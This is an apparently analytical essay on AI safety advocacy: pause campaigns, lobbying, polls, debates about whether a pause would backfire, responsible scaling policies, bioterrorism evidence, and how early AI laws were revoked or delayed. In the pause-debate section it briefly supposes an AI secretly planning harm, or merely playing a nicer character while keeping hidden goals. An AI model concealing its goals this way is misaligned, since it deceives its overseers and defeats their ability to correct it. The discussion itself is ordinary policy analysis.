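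Elmore took her model from campaigns against factory farming. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, welcomed the meat company Tyson's investment in a start-up that grows meat from cells, while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. Neither group seemed to undermine the other's work. She thought that radical groups could even make moderate ones look more reasonable.

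She also answered the complaint that advocates had nothing good to ask for. She argued that campaigners supply the "spirit of the law" by showing what the public wants and why, and that legislators and specialists then work out the specific rules. She thought a call for a pause was suitable because it was short and hard to misunderstand, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A pause would also, in her view, make companies prove that their systems were safe before going further. This division of labour between campaigners and specialists is reasonable, but it depends on the specialists knowing which rules would help. If they don't, a campaign may win a promise of action and leave the companies to fill in the details.

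Her historical evidence included votes for women, laws against drunk driving and the American prohibition of alcohol. These show that campaigns can change the law, though a list of successes gives little indication of how often campaigns fail. Prohibition was a famous mistake, which supports caution, but Americans repealed it after 13 years even though it was in their constitution, which suggests that even entrenched mistakes can be undone.

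Elmore named the politicization of AI as the biggest danger of her approach. She imagined Donald Trump calling for a pause and his opponents rejecting the idea overnight. She thought a broad coalition would reduce the danger, and that AI would become political whether or not her community took part.

### Meetings and polls

Before 2023, arguments about how officials would react were mostly guesswork. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue by Akash Wasil (writing as Orpheus) and hath, describes Wasil's attempt to find out. He was working for the Center for AI Safety and had little policy experience, so he first asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff. Several encouraged him and most were unsure, but one fairly prominent person explicitly told him not to go.

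He went anyway. In May and June 2023 he had about 50 to 70 meetings with staff, most of which he got by sending short emails to people he didn't know. He found the staff open-minded, eager to learn about AI and grateful to anyone who would explain what a large language model was, though he had expected some of them to laugh at the idea of extinction. Some sent him drafts their offices were working on, and a few introduced him to a total of two members of Congress.

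The practical results were smaller:

- About 10% of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a major part in someone else's.
- Roughly four staff members cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill.
- Many were worried but had no plans to do anything, and were glad that somebody else was working on it.

Wasil thought most of the trip's value came from finding those few allies. He warned that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and wouldn't have told him if he had wasted their time. Most of the people he met were also fairly junior. He had usually listed loss of control over AI among other dangers without stressing it, so the friendly reception is weaker evidence of how officials would respond to the argument that worried longtermists most.

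His account still counts against the fear that any inexperienced advocate would do damage, but it also gives the funders some support. Many staff asked whether he had draft legislation, and he didn't. He later wrote that he should have brought some, along with a one-page summary, since his written proposals ran to more than 20 pages. Bergal had turned down advocates in 2022 partly because their requests weren't good enough, and a year later interested staff wanted something more specific than he had brought.

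Staff at the Center for AI Policy, a new lobbying group in Washington, had the same access. They met more than 50 congressional staffers while drafting a model bill, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*.

Elmore relied on opinion polls for her claim that the public was ready. The results depend partly on the wording:

| Poll of US adults, 2023 | What people said | Share |
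|---|---|---|
| YouGov, the week after the pause letter | Supported a pause on AI research, under several wordings | 58–61% |
| Rethink Priorities' repeat of that poll | Supported a pause | 51% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, August | "We should go slowly and deliberately" | 82% |
| The same poll | Worried about extinction risks from machine intelligence | 76% |
| The same poll | Technology executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves | 82% |
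| A poll of 21–27 August | Supported a six-month pause | 58% |

The 82% in favour of going slowly means little, because few people will tell a pollster that they want a powerful technology to advance hastily and carelessly. The questions about a pause are better evidence because they name a specific measure, and a majority still supported it, though only narrowly in the repeat. In a later survey by NORC at the University of Chicago, 71% thought AI smarter than humans at most tasks was likely or had already arrived, but that expectation doesn't show what they want a government to do.

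None of these polls measures how much people care about AI compared with other issues. Grace had noticed in 2022 that people seldom needed convincing that AI was a problem but didn't consider it the most pressing one. Likewise, the staffers Wasil met had many other priorities. A public campaign can try to make people care more, which private advice to officials can't do.

### The argument over money

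By 2025 some advocates thought the community's spending had changed less than its opinions. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post from that April on the forum LessWrong, argued for moving resources to governance and outreach, which could give technical research more time. It also argued that even if the research succeeded, good governance would be necessary to prevent outcomes such as permanent totalitarian rule.

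Jason Green-Lowe (2025) made a fuller case the next month in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*. He had an obvious stake in the subject, since he directed the Center for AI Policy and had opened the same series of posts with an appeal for donations. The usual funders had turned the center down, and it had 30 days of money left.

He had used websites and LinkedIn pages to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out his own staff of ten, who expected to lose their jobs. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his guide to the series, he called the ratio backwards. He argued that research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it does little good if there are hardly any advocates, just as a one-person taco stand gains little from a full-time accountant.

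The comparison is too simple. Researchers can reach officials directly, as those at CSET did on export controls. But Green-Lowe's complaint applies better to the many governance papers that never discuss a particular law.

He then responded to the arguments for waiting. Some people still didn't know which policies would help. He answered that AI developers should at least have to consult someone else before releasing a billion-dollar model. This could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or an internal safety researcher with legal protection for speaking out. Others thought advocates weren't skilled enough yet, and he answered that advocacy improves only with practice.

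He estimated that his center's policies would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. Valuing a life at $1 million, he calculated that a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people was worth $1 trillion. But this assumes that the law can't raise the risk. If it had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by that amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit would be $200 billion, still far more than the cost. The law therefore only has to be somewhat more likely to help than to harm to justify its cost. At even odds the expected benefit would be zero, so someone who thinks the law is as likely to harm as to help has no reason to accept the calculation.

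He also argued that advocacy was urgent because legislation takes years. He thought even a bill with massive support in May 2025 would not produce working regulations until about October 2027. That support didn't exist, and building a movement might take three years, so 2030 was more realistic. Anyone who expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 was already late, which is also a reason to work on something faster than legislation.

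Green-Lowe also argued that waiting wouldn't keep opponents from noticing a bill, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 and at least one of them would see it. A reader objected that citing this number exaggerated the conflict, since most of those lobbyists dealt with other subjects and one firm's lobbyists had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Green-Lowe replied that he was counting only how many people were watching.

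Readers on LessWrong raised three other objections:

- One thought advocates had already created lasting Republican opposition by working with the Biden administration. Green-Lowe considered the opposition weaker than that, and agreed that advocates should have insisted on support from both parties.
- Another expected regulation to move investment abroad, even if the companies stayed. Green-Lowe was willing to give up a little American influence to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.
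- A third thought solving the technical problem was a better bet than trying to outspend a vastly richer industry on lobbying. Green-Lowe explained that he wanted to take people from governance research, not technical research. The commenter read his earlier post and agreed with him.

The appeal for donations failed. The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its operations in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. To restart, it wanted about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy gave CSET in three grants. The center seems to have made some hiring mistakes, and other advocacy groups survived, so the failed appeal doesn't prove that funders still objected to advocacy itself.

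### Private advice and public campaigns

People who favour advocacy disagree about how to do it. Some advise officials privately, take jobs in government or work on safety inside AI companies, an approach they call the "inside game". Others organize protests and petitions, as PauseAI does. In principle the two approaches should help each other, as Elmore argued, but their supporters often distrust one another.

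Insiders mostly fear losing access. If an AI company or a congressional office associates them with people shouting outside, it may stop taking their calls. They also worry that newcomers will make false claims or offend people. Wasil thought Washington's AI safety circle was too protective of its territory, but considered this worry genuine and reasonable.

Campaigners fear that access changes people, because someone whose salary or research depends on an AI company may be slow to say that the company should stop. Elmore added that the public finds it strange for people to help build a technology they consider deadly, and may conclude that their warnings are insincere. Green-Lowe similarly criticized groups in Washington that played down their interest in catastrophic risk to look like ordinary think tanks. Green-Lowe argued that officials would either believe these groups and have no special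 reason to call them in an AI emergency, or disbelieve them and have no reason to trust them.

Each side also has trouble checking the other's results. An adviser's best work may be secret, and "good relationships" with officials may never lead to anything. Wasil worried about rewarding people who gained influence and never used it. He came to think that outsiders overestimated how much was going on behind the scenes: "I don't think anyone has the ball." Protests are public, but their effect on votes is hard to determine.

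ControlAI, a campaign group, shows that the two approaches can overlap. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, its three-person team persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. They did this by talking openly about extinction, which many insiders had been reluctant to do, but they addressed politicians instead of crowds. Making a public statement is less risky for a politician than voting, so this support is better evidence that the message is acceptable than that it will lead to a law.

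The same article recommends a different message for the public, arguing that people organize around harms closer to their own lives. It cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Campaigners can therefore probably raise both subjects, though the experiments measured concern, not willingness to march or write to a legislator.

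A larger movement is also harder to control. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat an activist had purportedly made. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI had to condemn it again in 2026, after an attack by a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public chat server. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, some members of the public celebrated the attack, while AI safety insiders condemned it. Elmore had expected radicals to make moderates look reasonable, but that works only if officials can tell the two apart, and a group with an open chat server can't choose who joins it.

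## Objections from inside the AI safety community

Some of the most detailed opposition to the campaign for a pause came from people who shared the campaigners' fear of AI. A few thought a pause would make disaster more likely. Others wanted a pause under better conditions, or distrusted the advocates' evidence and growing influence.

### The debate of September 2023

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the EA Forum about whether to push for a pause. He wrote in *Debate series* (2023) that the Future of Life Institute's letter seemed unlikely to stop AI development but had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. He announced that eleven people had agreed to take part, including Elmore and researchers from MIRI, Redwood Research and AI Impacts.

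In *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate, Scott Alexander wrote that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but that they couldn't agree on what a pause meant, whether it was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse. At one end, Bensinger (2023) argued in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* that the world needed a pause on large training runs and couldn't delay its response. At the other, Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed any pause.

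| Contributor | Position |
|---|---|
| Greg Colbourn | Stop frontier development worldwide until there is a consensus that it is safe |
| Rob Bensinger, MIRI | Pause large training runs through a multilateral agreement, and ideally stop altogether |
| David Manheim | Regulate the most dangerous models now, as a prelude to a negotiated global moratorium |
| Anonymous researcher at a major AI lab | Pause only if AI systems pass set tests of dangerous ability |
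| Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI | Look for other policies, because an indefinite pause would probably do harm |
| Nora Belrose, EleutherAI | No pause, national or global |

The anonymous researcher argued that the type of pause matters. If governments banned all models above a certain level of computing power, they would have to keep lowering the limit, because methods and chips keep improving and a dangerous system takes less computing power each year. The researcher assumed that the minimum resources needed to destroy the world fall by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. At that rate, the limit would have to be 100,000 times lower after ten years. Eventually, governments would replace the ban or somebody would break it.

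The researcher preferred a conditional pause, which would start only when an AI system could do, for instance, at least ten of the tasks that the testing group ARC Evals had designed to detect dangerous abilities. One objection to this was that nobody can say clearly when the risk of doom is too high. The researcher replied that people who want to ban anything more powerful than GPT-4 have already picked a criterion, and that it isn't a very good one.

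Barnett feared that a pause would last too long. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research did, but legislators turn others into indefinite bans. He thought this could happen with AI, and that effective altruists would make it more likely if they campaigned for a pause without saying how it should end.

*AI pause debate* lists 167 comments on Belrose's post, and *AI pause debate 2023* lists ten on Manheim's overview of what a pause would involve. The difference probably reflects how provocative Belrose's argument was more than how many readers agreed with it.

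### How a pause could backfire

Belrose put the burden of proof on those campaigning for a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. She then described three ways a pause could increase the risk of catastrophe.

She thought a pause would damage research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their operators want. Researchers test a method, see how the system behaves, revise the method and try again. During a pause they could do this only with models no more powerful than GPT-4, which in her view people could already align pretty well. She compared this with the years before GPT-3, when researchers had no general system to study and relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She cited MIRI's failed research as one example.

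Belrose was also optimistic about what researchers could do with more powerful models. Developers can read and change every connection in a neural network. Parents have no such access to a child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably well behaved. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to each connection to improve the system's score. She argued that if a system were secretly planning to kill people, training would almost surely weaken the plan, because the plan would do nothing to improve the score.

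A commenter replied that training might only teach an AI system to play a nicer character, without changing its real goals. The commenter also thought MIRI's failure was poor evidence that alignment is easier than MIRI believed, since MIRI would probably have failed too if alignment was as hard as it believed. Belrose's history supports the claim that researchers learn more from capable systems than from theory, but it doesn't show that they had run out of things to learn from GPT-4. Karnofsky thought researchers in 2023 could already learn a huge amount from the systems they had.

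The second danger was that AI development would move elsewhere. Belrose expected any realistic pause to cover only some countries, because each government could gain a great deal by refusing to sign or by cheating. She predicted that the least cautious researchers would join labs abroad, perhaps working remotely, and that illegal labs would rent computers in countries outside the agreement. Governments in those countries would spend more on AI to get ahead. AI would still improve a little more slowly, but less careful people would be in charge of it.

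Her third argument concerned the end of the pause:

1. Governments stop developers from training larger models but don't stop chip companies from improving their chips, which have too many other uses.
2. The performance that a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. That makes it 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty.
3. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this extra computing power at once. The usual name for the stored-up potential is a hardware overhang.
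4. AI systems then improve abruptly. People have less time to find and correct faults, and can't use well-tested systems to check new ones that are only slightly more powerful.

Belrose believed almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from abrupt jumps like this. She thought governments could reduce the overhang by lifting a pause gradually, but she doubted they would manage it, because politicians would face growing pressure to lift the pause quickly as other countries caught up.

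The size of the overhang depends on the length of the pause. The open letter's minimum of six months is a fifth of the time chips take to double in performance, so they would have improved by only about 15%. The overhang argument is much stronger against the pauses of a decade or more that some campaigners wanted, unless those pauses also stopped work on chips.

Manheim accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, saying that nobody was proposing that a few countries pause and later remove all limits. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power, make clear that existing laws apply to AI and commit to building an international system of regulation. He thought a pause would be useful only if governments used the time to set up rules for afterwards. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee that an international agreement will follow, and that campaigners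 had to consider what would happen if it didn't. This seems right, though it doesn't answer Manheim's case for the preparatory steps, which could be useful even without a pause.

They also disagreed about whether an agreement was possible. Manheim pointed to treaties that have limited nuclear weapons and to the worldwide ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gerald Monroe, another commenter, replied that the great powers had restrained other countries only after building enormous arsenals of their own. He challenged Manheim to name any very powerful and profitable or military technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim admitted that CFCs were not quite what Monroe had in mind.

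Belrose would have opposed a global pause even if governments could agree on one, because she thought enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she put the chance of this at 30–40% if the pause worked, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 1–2%. If both outcomes are equally bad, these estimates imply that a pause would do far more expected harm than good, since it would remove at most two percentage points of risk and add at least 30.

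Someone could oppose a pause without sharing Belrose's optimism about alignment. If they put the risk from misalignment at 50% and expected a pause to halve it, the pause would remove 25 percentage points of that risk but add 30 points of risk from tyranny. If the chance of tyranny were only 5%, the same person should favour the pause. Belrose's estimate of tyranny therefore matters at least as much as her view of alignment, and she offered it as a ballpark figure without any calculation. Another commenter pointed out that a treaty with mutual inspections is very different from a world body with its own armed forces. Belrose thought an ordinary treaty was conceivable, but she considered it very likely that global governance would be necessary.

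### Regulation in practice

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn objected to heavy regulation in general. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), from July of that year, consists of four short stories about an imaginary American AI regulator and its effects:

- A safety researcher is worried about what a new model can do. Her manager makes her spend her time on a minor fault in how it recognizes faces, because the outdated rules require the company to fix it.
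- A small group asks for computing power to do harmless research on how models work. The regulator turns it down but approves large AI companies and defence contractors, which know how to fill in the forms.
- After a frightening film, the United States bans most AI research. The researchers move to other countries, and within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but in places that care less about safety.
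- A licensing law makes useful open models illegal. Everyone has to buy AI from a few large companies, which end up producing more than half of everything manufactured in the country.

1a3orn didn't expect all of these stories to come true, and some contradict each other on purpose, but 1a3orn predicted that heavy regulation, if it passed, would lead to more than one of these patterns. 1a3orn cited real parallels, such as an American environmental law that, as enforced, has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but few similar ones for renewables. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* raises another worry, that companies will present a dangerous new model as a small improvement on an old one to avoid expensive recertification, and compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX 8.

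These four stories are a useful answer to Grace, who argued in 2022 that even clumsy rules slow things down. In each story the rules do slow somebody down, but often the wrong people. The stories can't show how common this problem is, though, and they don't apply equally to every policy. A simple duty to report large training runs, for example, would give a regulator little chance to favour one company over another.

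Supporters of regulation knew that it often goes wrong. One of them argued, in the discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, that people had to try anyway because a world without it was even more likely to end in disaster. Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher, thought supporters had hardly considered how regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of their own regulator, might increase the risk from AI. He also borrowed the advice that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, since humanity probably loses whatever they do if they are right, but a reckless rescue attempt could cause harm if they are wrong.

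This is good advice for someone who is nearly certain of disaster. But someone who puts the risk at 20% could lose a great deal either by doing nothing or by supporting a bad law, so they have to compare particular laws.

### Karnofsky and responsible scaling policies

Karnofsky, unlike Belrose, would have liked a pause. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would halt general improvements in AI, production of more chips for large training runs, and work on important new algorithms. The halt would end once scientists could show how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe. Another halt might soon follow, and he thought it plausible that the whole process should take decades. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI somewhere between 10% and 90% if people developed it soon and in roughly the same way as they were then.

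But he feared that campaigners would get a "partial pause" instead. Some countries might join and others might not. A ban might cover large training runs but leave developers free to improve their algorithms and chips, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. With enough loopholes, cautious people would obey the rules while others raced ahead. Belrose described largely the same mechanisms, although the two disagreed completely about the ideal.

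Karnofsky considered two hypothetical partial pauses and judged both with low confidence. He thought it would probably be good if Congress, with broad public support, banned training runs above the current level of computing power until there was a convincing way to limit the risks. He thought this even if enforcement was weak at first and the ban did not restrict chips or algorithms. He thought it would be bad if a president did something similar by executive order, with patchy enforcement, and the next president was likely to reverse it.

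The two bans have much the same technical gaps, but the first has public support and looks likely to last, so it would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. Campaigners such as Elmore were trying to build that support, so Karnofsky's worry about partial pauses is partly a reason to help them.

Karnofsky put more effort into responsible scaling policies because people who disagreed about the danger could all accept them. Someone who thinks catastrophic AI is far away loses little by agreeing to stop if certain warning signs appear, and someone who thinks further scaling will help safety research can agree to the same condition. He also expected good regulation to be very hard to design, and hoped that companies' own policies would be a first attempt that others could learn from. He insisted that these policies were not enough, and that governments should almost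 certainly end up with stricter rules than companies set for themselves.

Readers argued about how much Anthropic had promised. One complained that its policy was unclear about when it would pause, for how long, and what would allow it to resume. Another called this complaint lazy and quoted Anthropic's commitment to pause if it hadn't met its safety requirements for models above a defined level of danger. A third thought that only one of the quoted conditions was specific, and that Anthropic still hadn't explained how a pause would end. Someone else asked whether Karnofsky's financial interest in the company had affected his preference.

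Some campaigners objected to the whole approach because they thought scaling up AI was reckless however responsibly a company did it. They also thought many people in AI safety privately agreed but wouldn't say so. One critic argued that a company that had promised to pause until its systems were safe would still face the competition that made it scale up in the first place, so it would be tempted not to pause, or to resume too soon.

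In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence for the critic's point, particularly because Anthropic's policy was the one defenders had cited as clear. It is less damaging to Karnofsky, who had said that voluntary policies couldn't contain the risks without regulation. He had also feared that a careful company might pause alone while its competitors continued. But the pledge lasted less than three years, which undermines the case for putting off demands for a law because companies had promised to stop voluntarily.

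Public support for a pause might also not extend to Karnofsky's ideal version, which would halt work on chips for more than ten years. A commenter calculated that this would practically dismantle Nvidia, with heavy job losses and a fall in the stock market. Another commenter wanted to make work on advanced AI socially unacceptable instead of formally regulating it. A taboo would have fewer legal loopholes, but nobody could decide when to end it.

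### The evidence on bioterrorism

Many advocates wanted to restrict open models, which developers publish for anyone to run and modify, partly because they worried that terrorists might use them to make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science*, published in autumn 2023, 1a3orn checked how well researchers had supported this claim by following every citation about biological risk in a respected GovAI policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*.

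1a3orn argued that a model adds to the danger only if it provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere and the lack of that information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in something else, such as producing the material in quantity, even a perfect tutor removes only 0.1% of it.

Few of the citations met either condition. The best evidence came from Anthropic, whose experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information from its models. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could help a bad actor more than the internet alone, but that the effect was probably small at the time. It didn't publish the data. Several other citations led back to a single experiment, in which three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave alarming answers,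 but no group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show whether chatbots made it easier. A newer study, in which people with some knowledge of biology questioned an open model, also lacked this comparison.

Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organizations involved. It gave GovAI at least $5 million over the years and SecureBio about $1.4 million. Two of the student experiment's authors worked for SecureBio. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation had either failed to notice the missing control group or had got what it wanted, research just good enough to cite. The grants are weak evidence that it wanted such research, since a funder that worries about biological weapons will naturally support people who share the worry. But the criticism of the experiments doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

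The post spread quickly. A number of AI researchers shared it on social media, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism* thought effective altruists should respond to the accusation against Open Philanthropy even if they disagreed with it. Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that crude claims about AI could turn researchers against any talk of risk, and an open-source supporter was now accusing his old foundation of paying for propaganda.

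1a3orn exaggerated in places. A reader pointed out that GovAI's researchers hadn't asked governments to ban existing models. The researchers had also stated in a footnote that they weren't claiming these models were too risky. They wanted developers to assess each model and keep it closed if the risks outweighed the benefits.

One of the researchers behind the newer study conceded that a search-engine control would have made it substantially more rigorous, and that it didn't show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk. But they defended their main point, that future models could act as cheap expert tutors. They asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on biological research in the next three to ten years. If not, they saw little reason for weapons research to be an exception. They proposed compulsory insurance against catastrophes.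 1a3orn considered this effectively a ban, arguing that the same requirement in 1995 would have prevented almost all open-source software.

The critique was largely right about the evidence available in 2023, but it can't settle what more capable models might do. Later work has tried to spell out the missing steps. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a peer-reviewed GovAI report, addresses how to convert tests of a model's abilities into estimates of risk.

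*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 extra expected deaths a year. Most of these deaths come from a small increase in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed around 30 million people. Raising the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points adds 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.3 points, or some deadlier pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, but it is explicit enough for critics to dispute specific numbers.

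### Seeking power

Ngo thought advocates were paying too little attention to how they looked from outside. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), then working at OpenAI, described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking". By this he meant that its members tended to do things that greatly increased their power, whatever their reasons. They raised a lot of money, sought influence in governments and companies, gave jobs and grants to people who shared their concerns, recruited students and tried to keep some research secret.

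Ngo accepted that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power. But he thought the AI safety community sought power more than most advocacy groups did, because its members judged actions mainly by their consequences, felt that time was short and concentrated on elites.

Ngo argued that because outsiders can't easily tell a sincere motive from an excuse, they look at who would gain power from a proposal and resist it if that worries them. Critics had already attacked the community's reliance on billionaires, and a movement to speed up AI had formed around open models. Ngo expected the problem to get worse as more people realized how much power AI could bring. Some people who were extremely good at winning power struggles would join in, and a small group of researchers might well lose to them.

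He suggested that the community do more to inform the public and to prevent anyone, itself included, from gaining too much power. He also thought it should care less about whether decision-makers were already worried about AI and more about whether they were competent, since the danger would become more obvious with time. His most important point, he thought, might be that people should stop believing it was their job to ensure that everything went well, because that belief leads them to try to control others, which provokes resistance, which makes them seek more control.

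This criticism applies as much to the older strategy as to the campaigns. Flynn and 80,000 Hours had advised people to seek positions of influence in government years before they knew what to ask for, and in 2022 Habryka had called such efforts somewhat uncooperative. Protesters are at least open about what they want. But Ngo applied the criticism to public demands too, because he thought most proposals for AI safety regulation would let people from the community decide which models companies could release.

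Several readers found it odd to hear this from an employee of OpenAI, a company seeking far more power than any advocacy group. Ngo added a disclosure and replied that people already expected companies to seek power. Another reader asked how he knew that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, or the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, sought any less power. Ngo had given reasons for his comparison but no measurements.

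A better reply was that asking a government to restrain AI companies gives the person asking very little power. Ngo answered that outsiders would resist anyway because they can't verify anyone's intentions. That may be true, but it is a claim about public reactions, and Wasil's friendly reception in Congress the year before suggests that officials didn't always resist advocates.

Readers also questioned the remedies. Will Aldred suggested that the community could become better at winning power struggles, though he admitted that this was uncooperative. Lukas Gloor doubted that competence and concern about AI were separate, because someone who still ignored the danger probably lacked some important skill. Ngo agreed, but thought that people who did worry about AI often lacked a different skill, because those who take abstract ideas seriously tend to be worse at acting in complex, fast-moving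 situations.

In a later comment on *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a reader argued that Ngo and his audience had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to avoid polarization. The reader thought that in the American electoral system, almost any prominent issue divides the parties, however cooperatively its advocates behave. Advocates would have to choose between keeping AI obscure and accepting some polarization to pass laws.

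### What the critics were against

None of these four critics opposed all policy advocacy, although Habryka's scepticism in 2022 came closer to doing so. Belrose argued against lobbying for a pause but, according to Manheim, supported stronger international regulation. 1a3orn objected to heavy regulation and to restrictions on open models, but said that making policy requires openly discussing its costs. Ngo wanted advocates to work differently. Karnofsky hadn't decided whether to make advocacy a priority himself, but thought that "at least someone should be trying it", partly to find out whether it was possible to mobilize the public.

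Of the four, Karnofsky most clearly changed his mind, and he did so before writing his piece. He said he hadn't favoured a pause a few years earlier, but changed his view because it was hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a catastrophically dangerous model. There is no clear sign that any of the four has moved much further since. Belrose edited her post to stress that she would oppose a global pause even if it were achievable. Ngo returned to related themes in a talk the following spring, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025).

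Others disliked only the slogan. *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare 2023) compares the campaign with local opposition to new housing. Opponents rarely say they want to stop construction. They call themselves affordable-housing advocates or environmental campaigners, and ask that new homes be cheap, attractive and harmless to wildlife, which hardly anyone can object to. The comparison suggests that people who want to slow AI should ask for safety requirements that companies would find hard to meet, without using the word "pause".

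This might be more effective, but Clare's example shows a drawback. People resent opponents of housing partly because they suspect the stated reasons aren't the real ones. If advocates asked for audits while privately hoping for a halt, they would give Ngo's suspicious outsiders a good reason to distrust them.

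## Does early AI policy lock in? The record since 2023

Flynn advised people to wait partly because he thought a mistaken AI policy would be hard to undo. In 2017 there were hardly any AI laws to test this on. By December 2026 governments had made several and cancelled, postponed or rewritten some of them.

A rule is locked in only if it does harm and survives even though the people who wrote it, or most experts, want to change it. Lasting a long time isn't enough, since people may still want the rule. If most experts support a harmful rule, the obstacle is what they believe, not the difficulty of changing the law.

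### A revoked order and a postponed deadline

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest AI models to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House notified Congress of the revocation that March in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

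Trump revoked Biden's AI order through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register 2025), which also cancelled dozens of Biden's orders on other subjects. He didn't need a vote in Congress, and he didn't have to show that the AI order had done harm. The case shows that a president can easily remove an early AI rule, but not that governments remove the bad ones and keep the good ones.

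This affects the value of acting early. In the earlier worked example, acting now is worth 10 because somebody undoes a bad policy 20% of the time, while a good policy always stays. Suppose instead that a new government cancels 20% of its predecessor's policies regardless of quality. The good case then contributes 40 instead of 50, the bad case subtracts 40, and acting now is worth nothing. This is true at any rate of cancellation, because the gains and losses shrink equally. The value of waiting falls only from 24 to about 19. Easy reversal therefore helps advocates only if people can tell afterwards which policies were mistakes. For anyone who thought the reporting rules were useful, their cancellation was a loss.

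The European Union changed its law more selectively. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU moved that date to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

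According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU delayed the deadlines because the technical standards and official guidelines that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Legislators dealt with that particular problem and left much of the act in place. National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the change for a broad pause in regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that the same amendment also added new prohibited practices.

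White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the amendment was signed on 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. If negotiations had run slightly longer, companies would have faced duties that they had no agreed way to meet. Postponing duties, as the EU did, is also easier than abolishing them. By 2028 there may be auditors, consultants and officials whose jobs depend on the high-risk rules, which could make the rules much harder to remove.

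### California's second attempt

California failed to enact one AI safety bill, then enacted a weaker one a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The comparison below draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million | Trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
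| Safety measures | Required before training, including the ability to shut the whole system down | Developers publish and follow their own plan for managing catastrophic risk |
| Release | Banned if a model posed an unreasonable risk | Allowed, with a public report on the risks |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Data centres | Had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model | No such duty |
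| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

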